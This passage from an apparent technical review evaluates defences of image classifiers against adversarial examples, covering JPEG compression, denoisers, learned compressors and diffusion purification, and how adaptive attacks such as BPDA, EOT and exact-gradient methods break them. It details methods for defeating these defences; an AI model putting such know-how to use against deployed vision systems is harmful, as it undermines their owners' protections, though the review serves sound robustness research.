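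In *Walking on the Edge*, PGD needed an average l2 change of 1.85 to fool Inception v3 on ImageNet pictures, while an attack that moves along the decision boundary needed 0.28. That version of PGD took only 100 fairly large steps for each of a few budgets. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used finer steps, so their version should come closer to the minimum. The gap also depended on the network. On CIFAR-10, PGD's average change was two to three times that of the better attacks for an ordinary network, but only about 1.2 times for an adversarially trained one. If the same holds here, PGD inflates the MSE90 of the undefended networks more than that of the adversarially trained ones, so the ratios understate the benefit of adversarial training.

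Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, offer a way to reduce this problem. They ran 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks and kept the smallest successful change that any of them found for each picture. Different implementations of the same attack gave significantly different results, so relying on a single attack is risky. They also compare attacks over the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size, because a single point, such as the median, does not show the rest of the curve. MSE90 is also a single point, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues plot the whole curve only for the most robust network in each case.

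The measurements also say little about robustness in the l∞ norm, which most of the adversarial training benchmarks use. The largest change to any pixel value is always at least as large as the root mean square change:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \ge \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt n} = \sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

If the smallest average change that fooled ResNet-50 on a picture were 4.5 grey levels, no l∞ attack with a budget of 4/255 could succeed on that picture. But PGD gives only an upper limit on the smallest change, so the inequality guarantees nothing in practice. It also does not show which of the more easily fooled pictures would survive an l∞ attack.

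### Changes too small for an image file

Undefended CLIP on Food-30 at 400 pixels has an MSE90 of 6.12 × 10⁻⁷, an average change of 0.2 grey levels. On attribution, the average change is 0.06 grey levels. An ordinary image file stores whole grey levels, so saving the attacked picture rounds each value and removes any change of less than half a level. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not mention rounding the attacked pictures.

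Two of them, Mauro Barni and Benedetta Tondi, had studied rounding before. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics*, Barni, Kallas and colleagues (2018) observed that rounding deletes some of an attack's subtle changes and makes the attack less effective on the network it was built for. In *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) modelled the perturbation as a random vector of fixed length to work out when rounding shrinks it. For large perturbations, rounding adds about 1/12 of a squared grey level to the mean squared change. When the mean squared change is below about 0.08, rounding reduces it. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, that threshold is an MSE of 0.08/255² ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.

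About 36 of the 128 MSE90 values for Food-30 and attribution fall below this threshold. Under the model, an average change of 0.2 grey levels would leave only about one pixel value in 80 different from the original after rounding, and an average change of 0.06 would leave practically none. Real perturbations may survive rounding somewhat better, because an attack can concentrate its changes on a few pixels.

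Rounding does not make these networks safe, because an attacker can plan for it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a greedy search that changes one whole-number pixel value at a time, which restored the attack's quality in every case. In *Walking on the Edge*, rounding only at the end led to an average l2 change of 1.43 on ImageNet, while rounding during the attack and adjusting the steps to account for it reduced this to 0.28. The same attack needed 0.16 without any rounding. Planning for rounding therefore made the MSE about three times as high as with no rounding in that test, but the change to the image was still very small.

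The rankings among the smallest values are less certain. On attribution at 400 pixels, 13 of the 16 networks have an MSE90 below the rounding threshold. JPEG beats adversarial training in this setting for CLIP, MobileNet and ResNet-50. CLIP with JPEG is above the threshold, at 0.45 grey levels, but for the two convolutional networks the comparison is between average changes of 0.12 and 0.18 grey levels. An attack that produced valid image files might lead to a different ranking.

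### Whether the attack accounted for the cleaning step

The preprocessing results depend heavily on how the attack handled the JPEG step and the denoiser, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not report. For a fair test, the gradients have to pass through the cleaning step as well as the classifier. If the attack took its gradients from the classifier alone but checked for success after cleaning, it would move in a poor direction and need a larger change, so the MSE90 would overstate the protection. If the attack used the classifier alone for both the gradients and the success check, the cleaning step would play no part in it, and the result would reflect only retraining on cleaned pictures.

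The JPEG results on Food-30 give some reason to suspect the second possibility. At 400 pixels, the attack fooled JPEG-defended CLIP with an average change of 0.16 grey levels. An ordinary JPEG encoder accepts only whole grey levels, so most of such a change would be rounded away before compression. The result is hard to explain if the attacked pictures passed through an ordinary encoder, unless the attack concentrated its changes on a few pixels. The team may instead have used an approximation of JPEG without rounding, which would let gradients through.

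For denoising, the cleaning step probably did help. Retraining CLIP's perceptron on attacked pictures barely helped on Food-30, so retraining it on denoised pictures is unlikely to explain a factor of 15 to 18. The denoiser must have either removed much of the perturbation or made useful gradients harder to compute. A better attack could overcome the gradient problem, but not necessarily the removal of the perturbation.

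Adversarial training has no cleaning step, so a failure to attack that step would have favoured only JPEG and denoising. It is therefore unlikely to explain adversarial training's lead over them on convolutional networks. CLIP's large gain from denoising is much less certain until someone repeats the test with an attack on the whole pipeline.

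## Tests in which the attacker does not know about the preprocessing

Most early tests of JPEG and denoising used defence-unaware attacks, which ignore the cleaning step T. The researcher computes each adversarial example x′ against the bare classifier f and counts how often f(T(x′)) is the right label. The share of lost accuracy that cleaning restores is then

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy after cleaning} - \text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy under attack}}$$

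These are in effect transfer tests, because the attacker optimises against the bare classifier f and the resulting images are then given to a different function, the full pipeline f(T(x)). High recovery means that the defence stops attackers who run a standard attack on a known classifier and do nothing more. It is weak evidence that the pipeline is robust, because nobody has searched for images that fool it.

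### JPEG results from 2016 to 2018

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, attacked OverFeat, an early convolutional network, on the ImageNet validation set. They used Goodfellow and colleagues' single-step attack, then compressed the images at quality 75. Clean accuracy was 58%.

| Budget in grey levels | Accuracy under attack | After JPEG | Recovery |
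|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% | 32% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 16% |

Recovery falls quickly as the perturbation grows, and Dziugaite and colleagues concluded that JPEG was far from a solution. To check whether any disturbance of the same size would work as well, they took the change JPEG made to each attacked picture, shuffled its values among the pixels, and added the result to the attacked picture. At a budget of one grey level, accuracy fell from 23% to 7%. The benefit therefore comes from the particular changes JPEG makes, not from adding noise to a fragile perturbation.

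In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) varied the JPEG quality from 100 down to 20 and retrained a network at each of nine settings. All nine networks then voted on nine compressed versions of each picture, giving 81 votes. On CIFAR-10, the single-step attack with a budget of about five grey levels cut the original network's accuracy from 82.9% to 29.0%, and the ensemble scored 79.6% on the same pictures. On German traffic signs, with a budget of about 20 grey levels, the ensemble raised accuracy from 41.0% to 73.4%, still well below the clean accuracy of 97.8%.

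Das and colleagues also tried DeepFool, which looks for the smallest l2 change that crosses a class boundary. Its success rate dropped most steeply at quality 100, where JPEG hardly rounds its coefficients. They suggested that DeepFool mainly attacks the colour channels, whose resolution JPEG reduces at every quality setting.

Their 2018 system, SHIELD, provides data for a simpler explanation. SHIELD compresses each 8×8 block at a quality drawn at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80, and lets four retrained networks vote. Das and colleagues tested it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, with attacks computed on an ordinary ResNet-50:

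| Cleaning step | No attack | DeepFool | Iterative attack, 4 grey levels | Single-step attack, 4 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 9.8% | 7.5% | 18.4% |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 75.0% | 74.4% | 52.5% | 44.0% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 72.3% | 71.9% | 61.5% | 50.5% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.7% | 67.3% | 62.4% | 55.8% |
| Median filter, 3×3 | 71.1% | 70.4% | 60.1% | 51.1% |
| Total variation, strongest setting | 69.1% | 68.7% | 62.4% | 53.6% |
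| SHIELD | 72.1% | 71.9% | 65.6% | 59.3% |

Judging by the listed l2 sizes, DeepFool's perturbations were about 30 times smaller than those of the single-step attack, or roughly 0.13 grey levels on average. Rounding to whole grey levels removes much of such a perturbation before compression starts, so the near-perfect recovery from DeepFool is mostly evidence that minimal perturbations are fragile. The results at four grey levels are a better test of JPEG. SHIELD's accuracy also declines as the perturbation budget grows, from 66.3% at two grey levels to 48.6% at eight under the single-step attack.

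The iterative attack does more damage than the single-step attack without cleaning, but less damage after any of the cleaning steps in the table. Taking many steps fits the perturbation closely to one classifier, so the perturbation works less well on a classifier that behaves slightly differently. Attacks transferred between networks show the same reversal.

JPEG's other advantage is speed. At quality 80, Das and colleagues compressed all 50,000 pictures in under two minutes on a desktop computer, at least 14 times faster than median filtering and 22 times faster than total variation denoising.

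### How much of the gain came from retraining

Guo and colleagues tested their defences in three stages, so the effects of cleaning and retraining can be separated. They measured a perturbation by dividing its l2 norm by the l2 norm of the picture. At the value used below, 0.06, the average change is about eight grey levels for a picture of medium brightness.

The first stage put the cleaning steps in front of an ordinary ResNet-50 with 76% clean accuracy. Total variation minimisation and image quilting restored accuracy under attack to 30–40%. Averaging predictions over 30 random crops restored it to 40–60%, perhaps because the network had been trained on random crops. The second stage used a network retrained on cleaned pictures but kept the same adversarial examples, and accuracy rose sharply. The third stage used new adversarial examples computed on the retrained networks, still without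 including the cleaning step in the attack.

For quilting, Guo and colleagues report these accuracies on a ResNet-50:

| Attack | Computed on the original network | Computed on the retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 69.7% |
| Single-step | 65.5% | 39.6% |
| Iterative | 65.6% | 33.2% |
| DeepFool | 65.2% | 34.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 64.1% | 30.5% |

About half of the apparent robustness came from attacking the wrong weights. In the third stage, JPEG did worse than quilting, and Guo and colleagues call it a weak defence. To test SHIELD, Das and colleagues computed the attacks on the original network, as in the second stage, so their results probably overstate its protection in the same way.

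Guo and colleagues also compared their defences with an adversarially trained network, which kept only 5.1% accuracy against the iterative attack. This result is a poor guide to adversarial training in general, because the network had been trained on single-step examples, which often fails against iterative attacks. The attacker also had full access to that network but did not know about the cleaning steps in Guo and colleagues' own defences. According to *Keep It Real* (2025), Shin and Song later bypassed the JPEG defence with a differentiable version of JPEG.

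### Ten networks and five cleaning steps

All of these tests used convolutional networks. In 2021, Aldahdooh and colleagues ran the broadest comparison with transformers. They picked 1,000 ImageNet pictures that all ten of their networks classified correctly, and attacked each network with ten steps of PGD and a budget of 4/255. The cleaning steps were a 3×3 median filter, non-local means, total variation minimisation, JPEG at quality 65, and cropping two pixels from each edge before rescaling. (A sixth, random remixing of the colour channels, started out in the study as an attack. It turned out to undo other attacks.)

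Converted from the error rates that Aldahdooh and colleagues report, the accuracies are:

| Network | Type | No cleaning | Median | Crop | JPEG | Total variation | Non-local means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Transformer | 0.1% | 3.7% | 2.6% | 8.2% | 38.0% | 56.2% |
| ViT-B | Transformer | 0.5% | 2.8% | 3.6% | 9.8% | 41.5% | 64.1% |
| ViT-L | Transformer | 1.2% | 3.5% | 6.3% | 11.8% | 41.4% | 66.8% |
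| ViT-Res | Hybrid | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.9% | 42.5% | 65.9% | 87.7% |
| TNT-S | Hybrid | 0.3% | 19.3% | 17.0% | 61.6% | 65.8% | 72.9% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | Hybrid | 0.1% | 41.9% | 25.3% | 75.0% | 75.7% | 77.2% |
| T2T-ViT-24 | Hybrid | 0.4% | 47.7% | 32.6% | 76.1% | 78.8% | 81.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 1.3% | 38.6% | 13.2% | 72.1% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| ResNeXt-50 | Convolutional | 1.6% | 43.7% | 18.2% | 77.5% | 74.6% | 70.6% |
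| VGG16 | Convolutional | 0.4% | 5.9% | 0.6% | 26.2% | 42.3% | 45.0% |

The plain vision transformers gained very little from JPEG or the median filter. Aldahdooh and colleagues also conclude that hybrids respond better to cleaning than either transformers or convolutional networks. For JPEG, this conclusion depends on including VGG16, an older network that recovered poorly in every test. Without it, the other two convolutional networks average 75% after JPEG, compared with 64% for the four hybrids. The hybrids' lead is clearer with non-local means.

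Non-local means also restored the correct prediction for more than half of the plain transformers' attacked images, so these networks benefit from some kinds of cleaning. Each method was tested at only one setting, so it is hard to tell whether JPEG compression is unsuited to transformers or was too weak at quality 65. The training data also differed. The plain transformers were pretrained on the 22,000-class version of ImageNet, while Aldahdooh and colleagues list the other networks as trained only on the 1,000-class version.

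### Do the perturbation spectra explain the difference?

Aldahdooh and colleagues argue that JPEG, median filtering and cropping help ResNets more than plain transformers because these methods mostly affect high frequencies. This agrees with the prediction from Park and Kim's work that JPEG should recover more accuracy for convolutional networks.

Their own spectra are evidence against this. They applied the DCT to the perturbations and found that those against ResNet-50 were concentrated at low frequencies, while those against transformers were spread over the whole range. JPEG preserves low frequencies best, so if the spectra are representative, the perturbations against ResNet-50 should have survived compression, but compression raised its accuracy from 1% to 72%. In the example for the PGD attack used in the table, the perturbation against T2T-ViT-14 is spread much more widely than the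 one against ResNet-50, although the two networks recovered almost equally.

There is good reason to distrust the spectra, because they come from individual example pictures. Yin and colleagues averaged over a whole test set and found a roughly flat spectrum for an ordinary convolutional network. The ranking of the models also changes with the attack. Under an l1 version of PGD, perturbations against the ResNets were spread more widely than those against ViT-S, ViT-B and T2T-ViT-14.

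A network's sensitivity may matter more than which frequencies hold most of the perturbation's energy. A perturbation spread over all frequencies still has a low-frequency part after JPEG. Park and Kim found that random low-frequency noise harms a vision transformer more than a ResNet, so what remains could be enough to fool the transformer. Non-local means, which here averaged over windows 23 pixels wide, may also remove some of the low-frequency part. This explanation would fit the table, but confirming it would require attacking each network in separate frequency bands.

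### The same networks under a randomised attack

Aldahdooh and colleagues repeated the test with expectation over transformation (EOT). This attack applies randomly chosen cleaning steps while it runs and follows the average gradient, which favours perturbations that survive cleaning. It is a first move towards an adaptive attack, and most of the recovered accuracy disappeared:

| Network | JPEG, ordinary PGD | JPEG, EOT | Non-local means, ordinary PGD | Non-local means, EOT |
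|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 9.8% | 5.2% | 64.1% | 13.6% |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 76.1% | 29.9% | 81.9% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 72.1% | 14.6% | 73.1% | 18.7% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.5% | 20.7% | 70.6% | 20.2% |

T2T-ViT-24 kept the most accuracy, but the attack was too weak to show that this network is more robust. On nine of the ten networks, EOT did worse against cropping than the ordinary attack, which ignored cropping. A perturbation that works against all five cleaning steps is harder to find than one that works against a single step, so an attacker who knew which step was in use could probably do better.

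### Attacks made on a substitute network

Transfer attacks often fail even when the target has no defence. In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO*, Rando, Naimi and colleagues (2022) ran PGD on a ResNet-50 with a budget of about eight grey levels. A ViT-B classified 74.9% of the resulting images correctly, compared with 80.2% of clean ones. When they attacked the ViT-B instead, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.7% to 59.7%. Aldahdooh and colleagues also found that examples from two query-based attacks transferred better from transformers to convolutional networks than the reverse.

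A transfer test of a defence needs an undefended network for comparison. Das and colleagues used a single-step attack on ResNet-50 to make adversarial images, then tested them on Inception-v4. They report 71.0% accuracy with JPEG compression but give no figure without it, so the contribution of compression is unknown.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) benchmark both defended and undefended networks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They made adversarial examples on ResNet-50 with a large perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives the share of images each target misclassified under three attacks: plain iterative, iterative with momentum (which carries over part of each earlier step), and GRA, which combines gradients from several points around the image.

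| Target | Plain iterative | With momentum | GRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, undefended | 36.5% | 57.9% | 84.6% |
| ViT, undefended | 7.5% | 14.5% | 46.3% |
| Swin, undefended | 15.7% | 28.1% | 70.9% |
| Adversarial training | 39.7% | 40.6% | 49.7% |
| Representation-guided denoiser | 5.9% | 17.9% | 73.6% |
| NRP, a learned purifier | 42.3% | 58.5% | 75.4% |
| DiffPure | 8.7% | 13.3% | 41.3% |

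A better attack can defeat some cleaning steps even when the attacker does not know they exist. Against the plain iterative attack, the representation-guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues looks like the best defence and adversarial training like one of the worst. Under GRA, the denoiser's error rate is twelve times as high as under the plain attack. DiffPure holds up better against GRA but still misclassifies about a third of the images.

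The adversarially trained network changes least, by ten points. Its error rate is high under the weakest attack, probably largely because Wang and colleagues also count pictures that the network would have misclassified without an attack. Newer adversarially trained networks make fewer such mistakes. In *Fast Preemptive Robustification*, Liang and Pun (2026) transferred attacks from ResNet-50 and ViT-B to four of these newer networks, including a transformer by Singh and colleagues and a ConvNeXt-L with MeanSparse. The average success rate was 12.1% over budgets from 4/255 to 16/255.

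Liang and Pun also averaged the perturbations that ten networks produced for the same picture, to find what they had in common. They compared this average with the picture's fine detail, extracted with an edge filter. The cosine similarity was about −0.2, whereas it was close to zero for a single network, so the shared part of an attack tends to weaken the picture's edges and texture. Sharpening pictures before the attacker gets them lowered the success of transfer attacks by an average of 12.7 points. JPEG and most denoisers instead smooth fine detail, which may limit how well they counter this part of an attack.

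Black-box attacks can also succeed against JPEG compression on small images. In *Latent Danger Zone* (2025), an attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 still succeeded on 65.4% of images after JPEG and 83.7% after NRP.

### Attacks that only query the system

The most restricted attacker sees only the final label. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced an attack for this setting. The attack starts from a heavily changed image and moves along the class boundary towards the original. The paper argued that attacks that use only labels withstand simple defences better than attacks that need gradients.

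An unknown preprocessing step hinders decision-based attacks. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) found that adding a single step, such as resizing or compression, before an ImageNet ResNet could raise the average l2 change an attack needed from 3.7 to 28.5. Neither more queries nor careful tuning solved the problem. The attack tries many slightly different images, and preprocessing maps many of them to the same output, so the attacker learns nothing from those queries.

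Suppose the system shrinks a picture from 1024 to 224 pixels per side by keeping one pixel in 21. An attacker who does not know this spreads the perturbation over all the pixels, and most of it is lost when the image is resized. The l2 norm of the perturbation should then grow by a factor of 1024/224 ≈ 4.6. For HopSkipJump, one of the attacks tested, it rose from 3.6 to 16.5, which matches that factor.

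This comparison overstates the protection because the l2 norm is misleading across picture sizes. The average change per pixel value is about 2.4 grey levels in both cases, so the uninformed attacker's picture is about as visibly altered as before. An attacker who knew about the resizing could leave 20 of every 21 pixels untouched.

Sitawarin and colleagues built attacks that use knowledge of the preprocessing. For cropping and resizing, the attacker runs the usual attack on images already at the classifier's input size, then computes the smallest change to the full-size original that produces the same result. With cropping from 256 to 224 pixels, this reduced HopSkipJump's average change from 4.2 to 3.6, the same as with no cropping.

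The attacker needs a different method for JPEG because its rounded output cannot take arbitrary values. The attacker compresses each trial picture before sending it, so the trials differ only in ways that survive compression. The attacker then uses the returned labels to estimate the gradient for the compressed picture, and a differentiable approximation of JPEG to convert this into a gradient for the original.

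An attacker can find out which preprocessing step a system uses. Sitawarin and colleagues identified common steps using only the labels the system returned, often in a few hundred queries, and an attacker has to do this only once per system. Their least efficient attack that used this knowledge did better than every attack without it.

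## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the preprocessing

An adaptive attacker runs PGD on the whole pipeline, f(T(x)). If T is a blur or a small denoising network, ordinary software can compute the gradient. With JPEG compression and diffusion purification, the gradient is zero, is noisy or takes a lot of computation to obtain. Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker but does not remove the adversarial examples. Such a defence looks robust until someone finds those examples with a better search method.

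### Getting a usable gradient

Rounding has zero gradient almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow. In the earlier example at quality 75, a coefficient change of 16 came to 0.32 quantisation steps and rounded to 0. A change of 17 or 20 also rounds to 0, so the slope there is zero.

The colour conversion, the averaging of colour values and the DCT are all linear and pass gradients on without trouble, so Shin and Song (2017) mainly had to replace the rounding. Their differentiable JPEG uses

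$$\mathrm{round}(z) + \big(z - \mathrm{round}(z)\big)^3$$

At z = 0.32 this gives 0.03, with a slope of 0.31. The output is still close to that of real JPEG, but the attacker can now tell from the slope that increasing the coefficient further will change the image.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner proposed a more general method in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. In backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attacker runs the real cleaning step forward and uses an approximation of it only to compute the gradient. The simplest approximation is the identity, which assumes that T returns its input unchanged:

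$$\nabla_x L\big(f(T(x)), y\big) \approx \nabla_z L\big(f(z), y\big)\Big|_{z=T(x)}$$

If the identity is too crude, the attacker can train a network to imitate T and compute the gradient through that.

Randomness causes a different problem. A diffusion purifier draws new noise every time it runs, so a perturbation that works with one draw may fail with the next. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), the method that Aldahdooh and colleagues used against a random choice of cleaning steps. The attacker averages the gradient over K draws:

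$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_T\big[L(f(T(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x L\big(f(T_k(x)), y\big)$$

Averaging the gradient over K random runs of a defence shrinks the noise by a factor of about √K and takes K times as much computation. If K is too small, a defence can look much better than it is. Guesmi and Shafique (2025) measured this in *DRIFT* for their own defence, which passes each picture through one of four small learned filters, chosen at random. With an attack budget of 4/255, a ViT-B/16 behind the filters kept 57.6% accuracy when K was 5, 44.4% when it was 10 and 38.6% when it was 20. Because there are only four filters, an attacker could also get the exact average by running each one once.

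Plain JPEG contains no randomness, so EOT adds nothing against it. SHIELD, which picks a random quality for each block, does call for it.

### Why the identity works for JPEG and fails for diffusion

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, compared how several cleaning steps change an unattacked image. JPEG and simple filters changed it little, while diffusion purifiers noticeably changed its structure. They conclude that the identity function is a reasonable approximation of JPEG but a poor one of diffusion.

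The attack depends on how the output changes when the input changes, so an output close to the input is not enough to justify treating the preprocessing as the identity. JPEG quantisation also has an average slope of 1, like the identity, because it is a step function whose steps are as high as they are wide. The approximation is wrong for any single coefficient but roughly right over many of them. It works least well at high frequencies, where most coefficients stay on the step around zero.

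A diffusion purifier has no such average slope. It suppresses whatever the model treats as noise and rebuilds the rest, so a change to the input may vanish or come out in a different form. An attacker who replaces the purifier with the identity when computing gradients learns which changes to the purified picture would fool the classifier, but not which changes to the input would produce them.

On ImageNet, *Keep It Real* reports that ten PGD steps with the identity approximation cut a JPEG-defended ResNet-50's accuracy from 70.3% to 18.7% at a budget of 4/255. Du and colleagues used the same approximation against DiffPure on CIFAR-10, with 100 steps, 20 draws per step and a budget of 8/255. DiffPure kept 80% to 86% accuracy, depending on how they scored it, but 42% to 44% when the attack used exact gradients.

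### JPEG loses its protection on both architectures

The researchers at ETH Zürich behind *Keep It Real* ran several adaptive attacks on each defence and reported the strongest. They used the ImageNet validation set, or 5,000 pictures from it for the slower attacks. These are the accuracies for JPEG:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 74.8% |
| Defence-unaware PGD, 4/255 | 65.7% | 36.9% |
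| Strongest adaptive attack, 4/255 | 5.19% | 0.88% |
| Strongest adaptive attack, 8/255 | 0.24% | 0.04% |

JPEG compression protects the convolutional network far better than the transformer when the attacker is unaware of the defence, which agrees with the results of Aldahdooh and colleagues. When the attacker accounts for the compression, the convolutional network's lead shrinks from 29 points to four, as expected from the frequency measurements.

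Even the 5.19% accuracy is too high, because it comes from an attack that took 100 steps through a network trained to imitate JPEG. When the researchers instead took 400 steps through differentiable JPEG, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 0.26%.

Earlier work by some of the same researchers had suggested that compressing a picture repeatedly gives much stronger protection. *Keep It Real* tests this at 8/255. With 50 rounds of JPEG, accuracy was 67.9% when the attacker computed gradients through all 50 rounds, but 7.1% when the attacker computed them through only one round against the same defence. The first round leaves most coefficients at rounding points, where differentiable JPEG has a slope of zero, so further rounds probably multiply the gradient by numbers close to zero. Perturbations computed through 25 rounds lowered the accuracy of an undefended classifier only from 80.6% to 78.9%,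 which confirms that attacking through many rounds produces weak perturbations.

### Compressors that invent realistic detail

A learned compressor uses one neural network to encode the picture and another to decode it. Developers can train these networks for two different goals. Low distortion means that the decoded picture is close to the original, value by value. High realism means that decoded pictures as a group are hard to tell from natural ones, even if the details are wrong. A realistic compressor that has discarded the texture of a tree's leaves fills in plausible new leaves. The training loss combines both goals with the size of the compressed file:

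$$\mathcal{L} = \text{file size} + \lambda \cdot \text{distortion} - \beta \cdot \text{realism}$$

Two of the compressors, CRDR and MRIC, let the user vary β within a single network. HiFiC is a realistic counterpart of an older design called Hyperprior, and ELIC aims only at low distortion. The attacked accuracies are for the strongest attack at 4/255:

| Compressor | ResNet-50, no attack | ResNet-50, attacked | ViT-B/16, no attack | ViT-B/16, attacked |
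|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 1.0% | 80.4% | 0.2% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 11.8% | 70.8% | 10.1% |
| ELIC | 60.0% | 16.4% | 68.2% | 14.1% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 16.3% | 52.2% | 14.4% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 34.5% | 68.8% | 27.3% |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.8% | 26.7% | not tested | not tested |
| MRIC, high realism | 63.1% | 39.0% | not tested | not tested |

The researchers conclude that realism, more than compression itself, makes these pipelines hard to attack. The comparison between Hyperprior and HiFiC is weak evidence for this, because Hyperprior hardly lowers clean accuracy and so presumably changes images much less. CRDR and MRIC allow a better comparison, since raising β alone increased accuracy for both, with and without an attack. The transformer again does slightly worse than the ResNet with every compressor, despite its higher clean accuracy.

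### Ten attack steps and four hundred

A figure of 39% would exceed the 34.9% that Mao and colleagues list for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, so it matters whether a better attack would lower it. *Keep It Real* gives several reasons to think that high realism does more than mask gradients.

One check is to attack with a large perturbation budget, where an attacker with useful gradients should eventually succeed on nearly every picture. At 16/255 and 400 steps, CRDR with high realism kept only 1.3% accuracy. This shows that its gradients are informative, but not that they are good enough to find the small perturbations that matter at 4/255. Hyperprior kept 77.8%, and almost as much when the researchers replaced its gradients with random numbers. Its gradients therefore carried no information, and an attack through an imitation network then broke it.

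The researchers also plotted the loss around attacked images. It varied about six times as much with CRDR as without it, but no more at high realism than at low. Realism therefore does not seem to add gradient masking, although the compressor itself may cause some. At 4/255, attacks using exact gradients were more effective than those using either form of BPDA, which would be surprising if the exact gradients were badly masked.

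The number of attack steps matters more than any of this. Most of the results in the table, including all those for MRIC, come from PGD with ten steps. The researchers repeated the attack on CRDR with more steps, using 5,000 pictures and a budget of 4/255:

| PGD steps | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 7.7% | 19.9% |
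| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

Over 400 steps, CRDR loses almost half of its apparent robustness at high realism, although the figures level off towards the end. It still keeps 31% of its clean accuracy at high realism, compared with 17% at low realism. MRIC's 39% has not been tested this way. If it fell in the same proportion as CRDR's, it would end up near 21%.

Even 19% may be too high an estimate of CRDR's accuracy under attack. At 8/255, an attacker who computed gradients with a lower realism setting than the defence used cut accuracy to 21.2%, compared with 23.9% for exact gradients. Exact gradients should produce the stronger attack unless something is masking them. When the researchers ran CRDR several times in a row, attacks through fewer rounds also did better than attacks through the same number as the defence used, and the researchers accept in their appendix that some masking remains.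 They did not test a 400-step attack with the mismatched realism setting.

### DiffPure falls from 71% to 43%

Diffusion purification also produces highly realistic pictures, and it is much harder to attack properly. The purifier calls a large network about a hundred times. To compute a gradient, ordinary software stores the intermediate results of every call, and these soon exceed a graphics processor's memory.

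The DiffPure paper used the adjoint method, which needs little memory but only approximates the gradient, and reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim (2023) argued that this method overstates robustness, and computed gradients through a surrogate process with fewer, longer denoising steps. The DiffAttack paper, from the same year, added a loss at intermediate steps to guide the search and reported 46.88% robust accuracy.

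Du and colleagues found a way to compute the exact gradient, using a standard technique called gradient checkpointing. Their attack, MEFA, saves only the picture xₜ and the random noise zₜ at each denoising step. It then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time and applying the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}} \cdot \frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t}$$

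Memory use no longer grows with the number of steps, and the time roughly doubles. Saving the noise is essential, because fresh noise would give the gradient of a different run.

They ran the older attacks on the same randomly chosen CIFAR-10 pictures, with a budget of 8/255 for each attack and a WideResNet-28-10 as the classifier. The last two columns give accuracy when the defender purifies each attacked picture once and when the defender averages the classifier's outputs over 50 purifications.

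| Attack on DiffPure | Pictures | One purification | Fifty purifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 100 | 88.3% | 91.7% |
| DiffAttack | 510 | 55.5% | 61.6% |
| Lee and Kim's surrogate process | 510 | 50.4% | 50.6% |
| MEFA | 510 | 45.7% | 42.8% |

With 510 images, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. The gap between MEFA and the adjoint method is far too large to be due to chance, but MEFA's lead over the surrogate process is less certain. Clean accuracy was also lower in the surrogate test, at 80% with one purification instead of 89%, which may explain part of the remaining accuracy gap.

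Du and colleagues attacked DiffPure on 100 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 4/255. A ResNet-50 behind DiffPure classified 24% of the attacked images correctly with one purification and 22% with fifty, whereas the DiffPure paper reported 40.93%. A wider ResNet classified about a third correctly, compared with the reported 44.39%. With 100 images, the margin of error is eight or nine percentage points.

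DiffPure is more robust against l2 attacks. With a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy under attack was 70% with one purification and 78% with fifty, close to the 76% average that Bunzel lists for adversarially trained networks at that budget. Those networks were trained specifically against l2 attacks, while DiffPure's training included no attacks.

Accuracy fell most for purification with an energy-based model, which took 1,500 steps per image. The original evaluation, which used BPDA, reported 54.9% accuracy under attack. Du and colleagues retrained the model with a smooth activation function, because the original function's second derivative was zero, which led to poor gradients. The retrained model's accuracy was 49.8% under BPDA and 6.1% under an attack that used exact gradients.

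### Scoring a defence that gives different answers

These studies disagree partly about what counts as a successful attack. Suppose the classifier labels an attacked picture correctly in 60% of purification runs. The defence succeeds 60% of the time if it is scored on one run, and nearly always if the results are averaged over 50 runs. It almost always fails if a single error in 100 runs counts as a successful attack.

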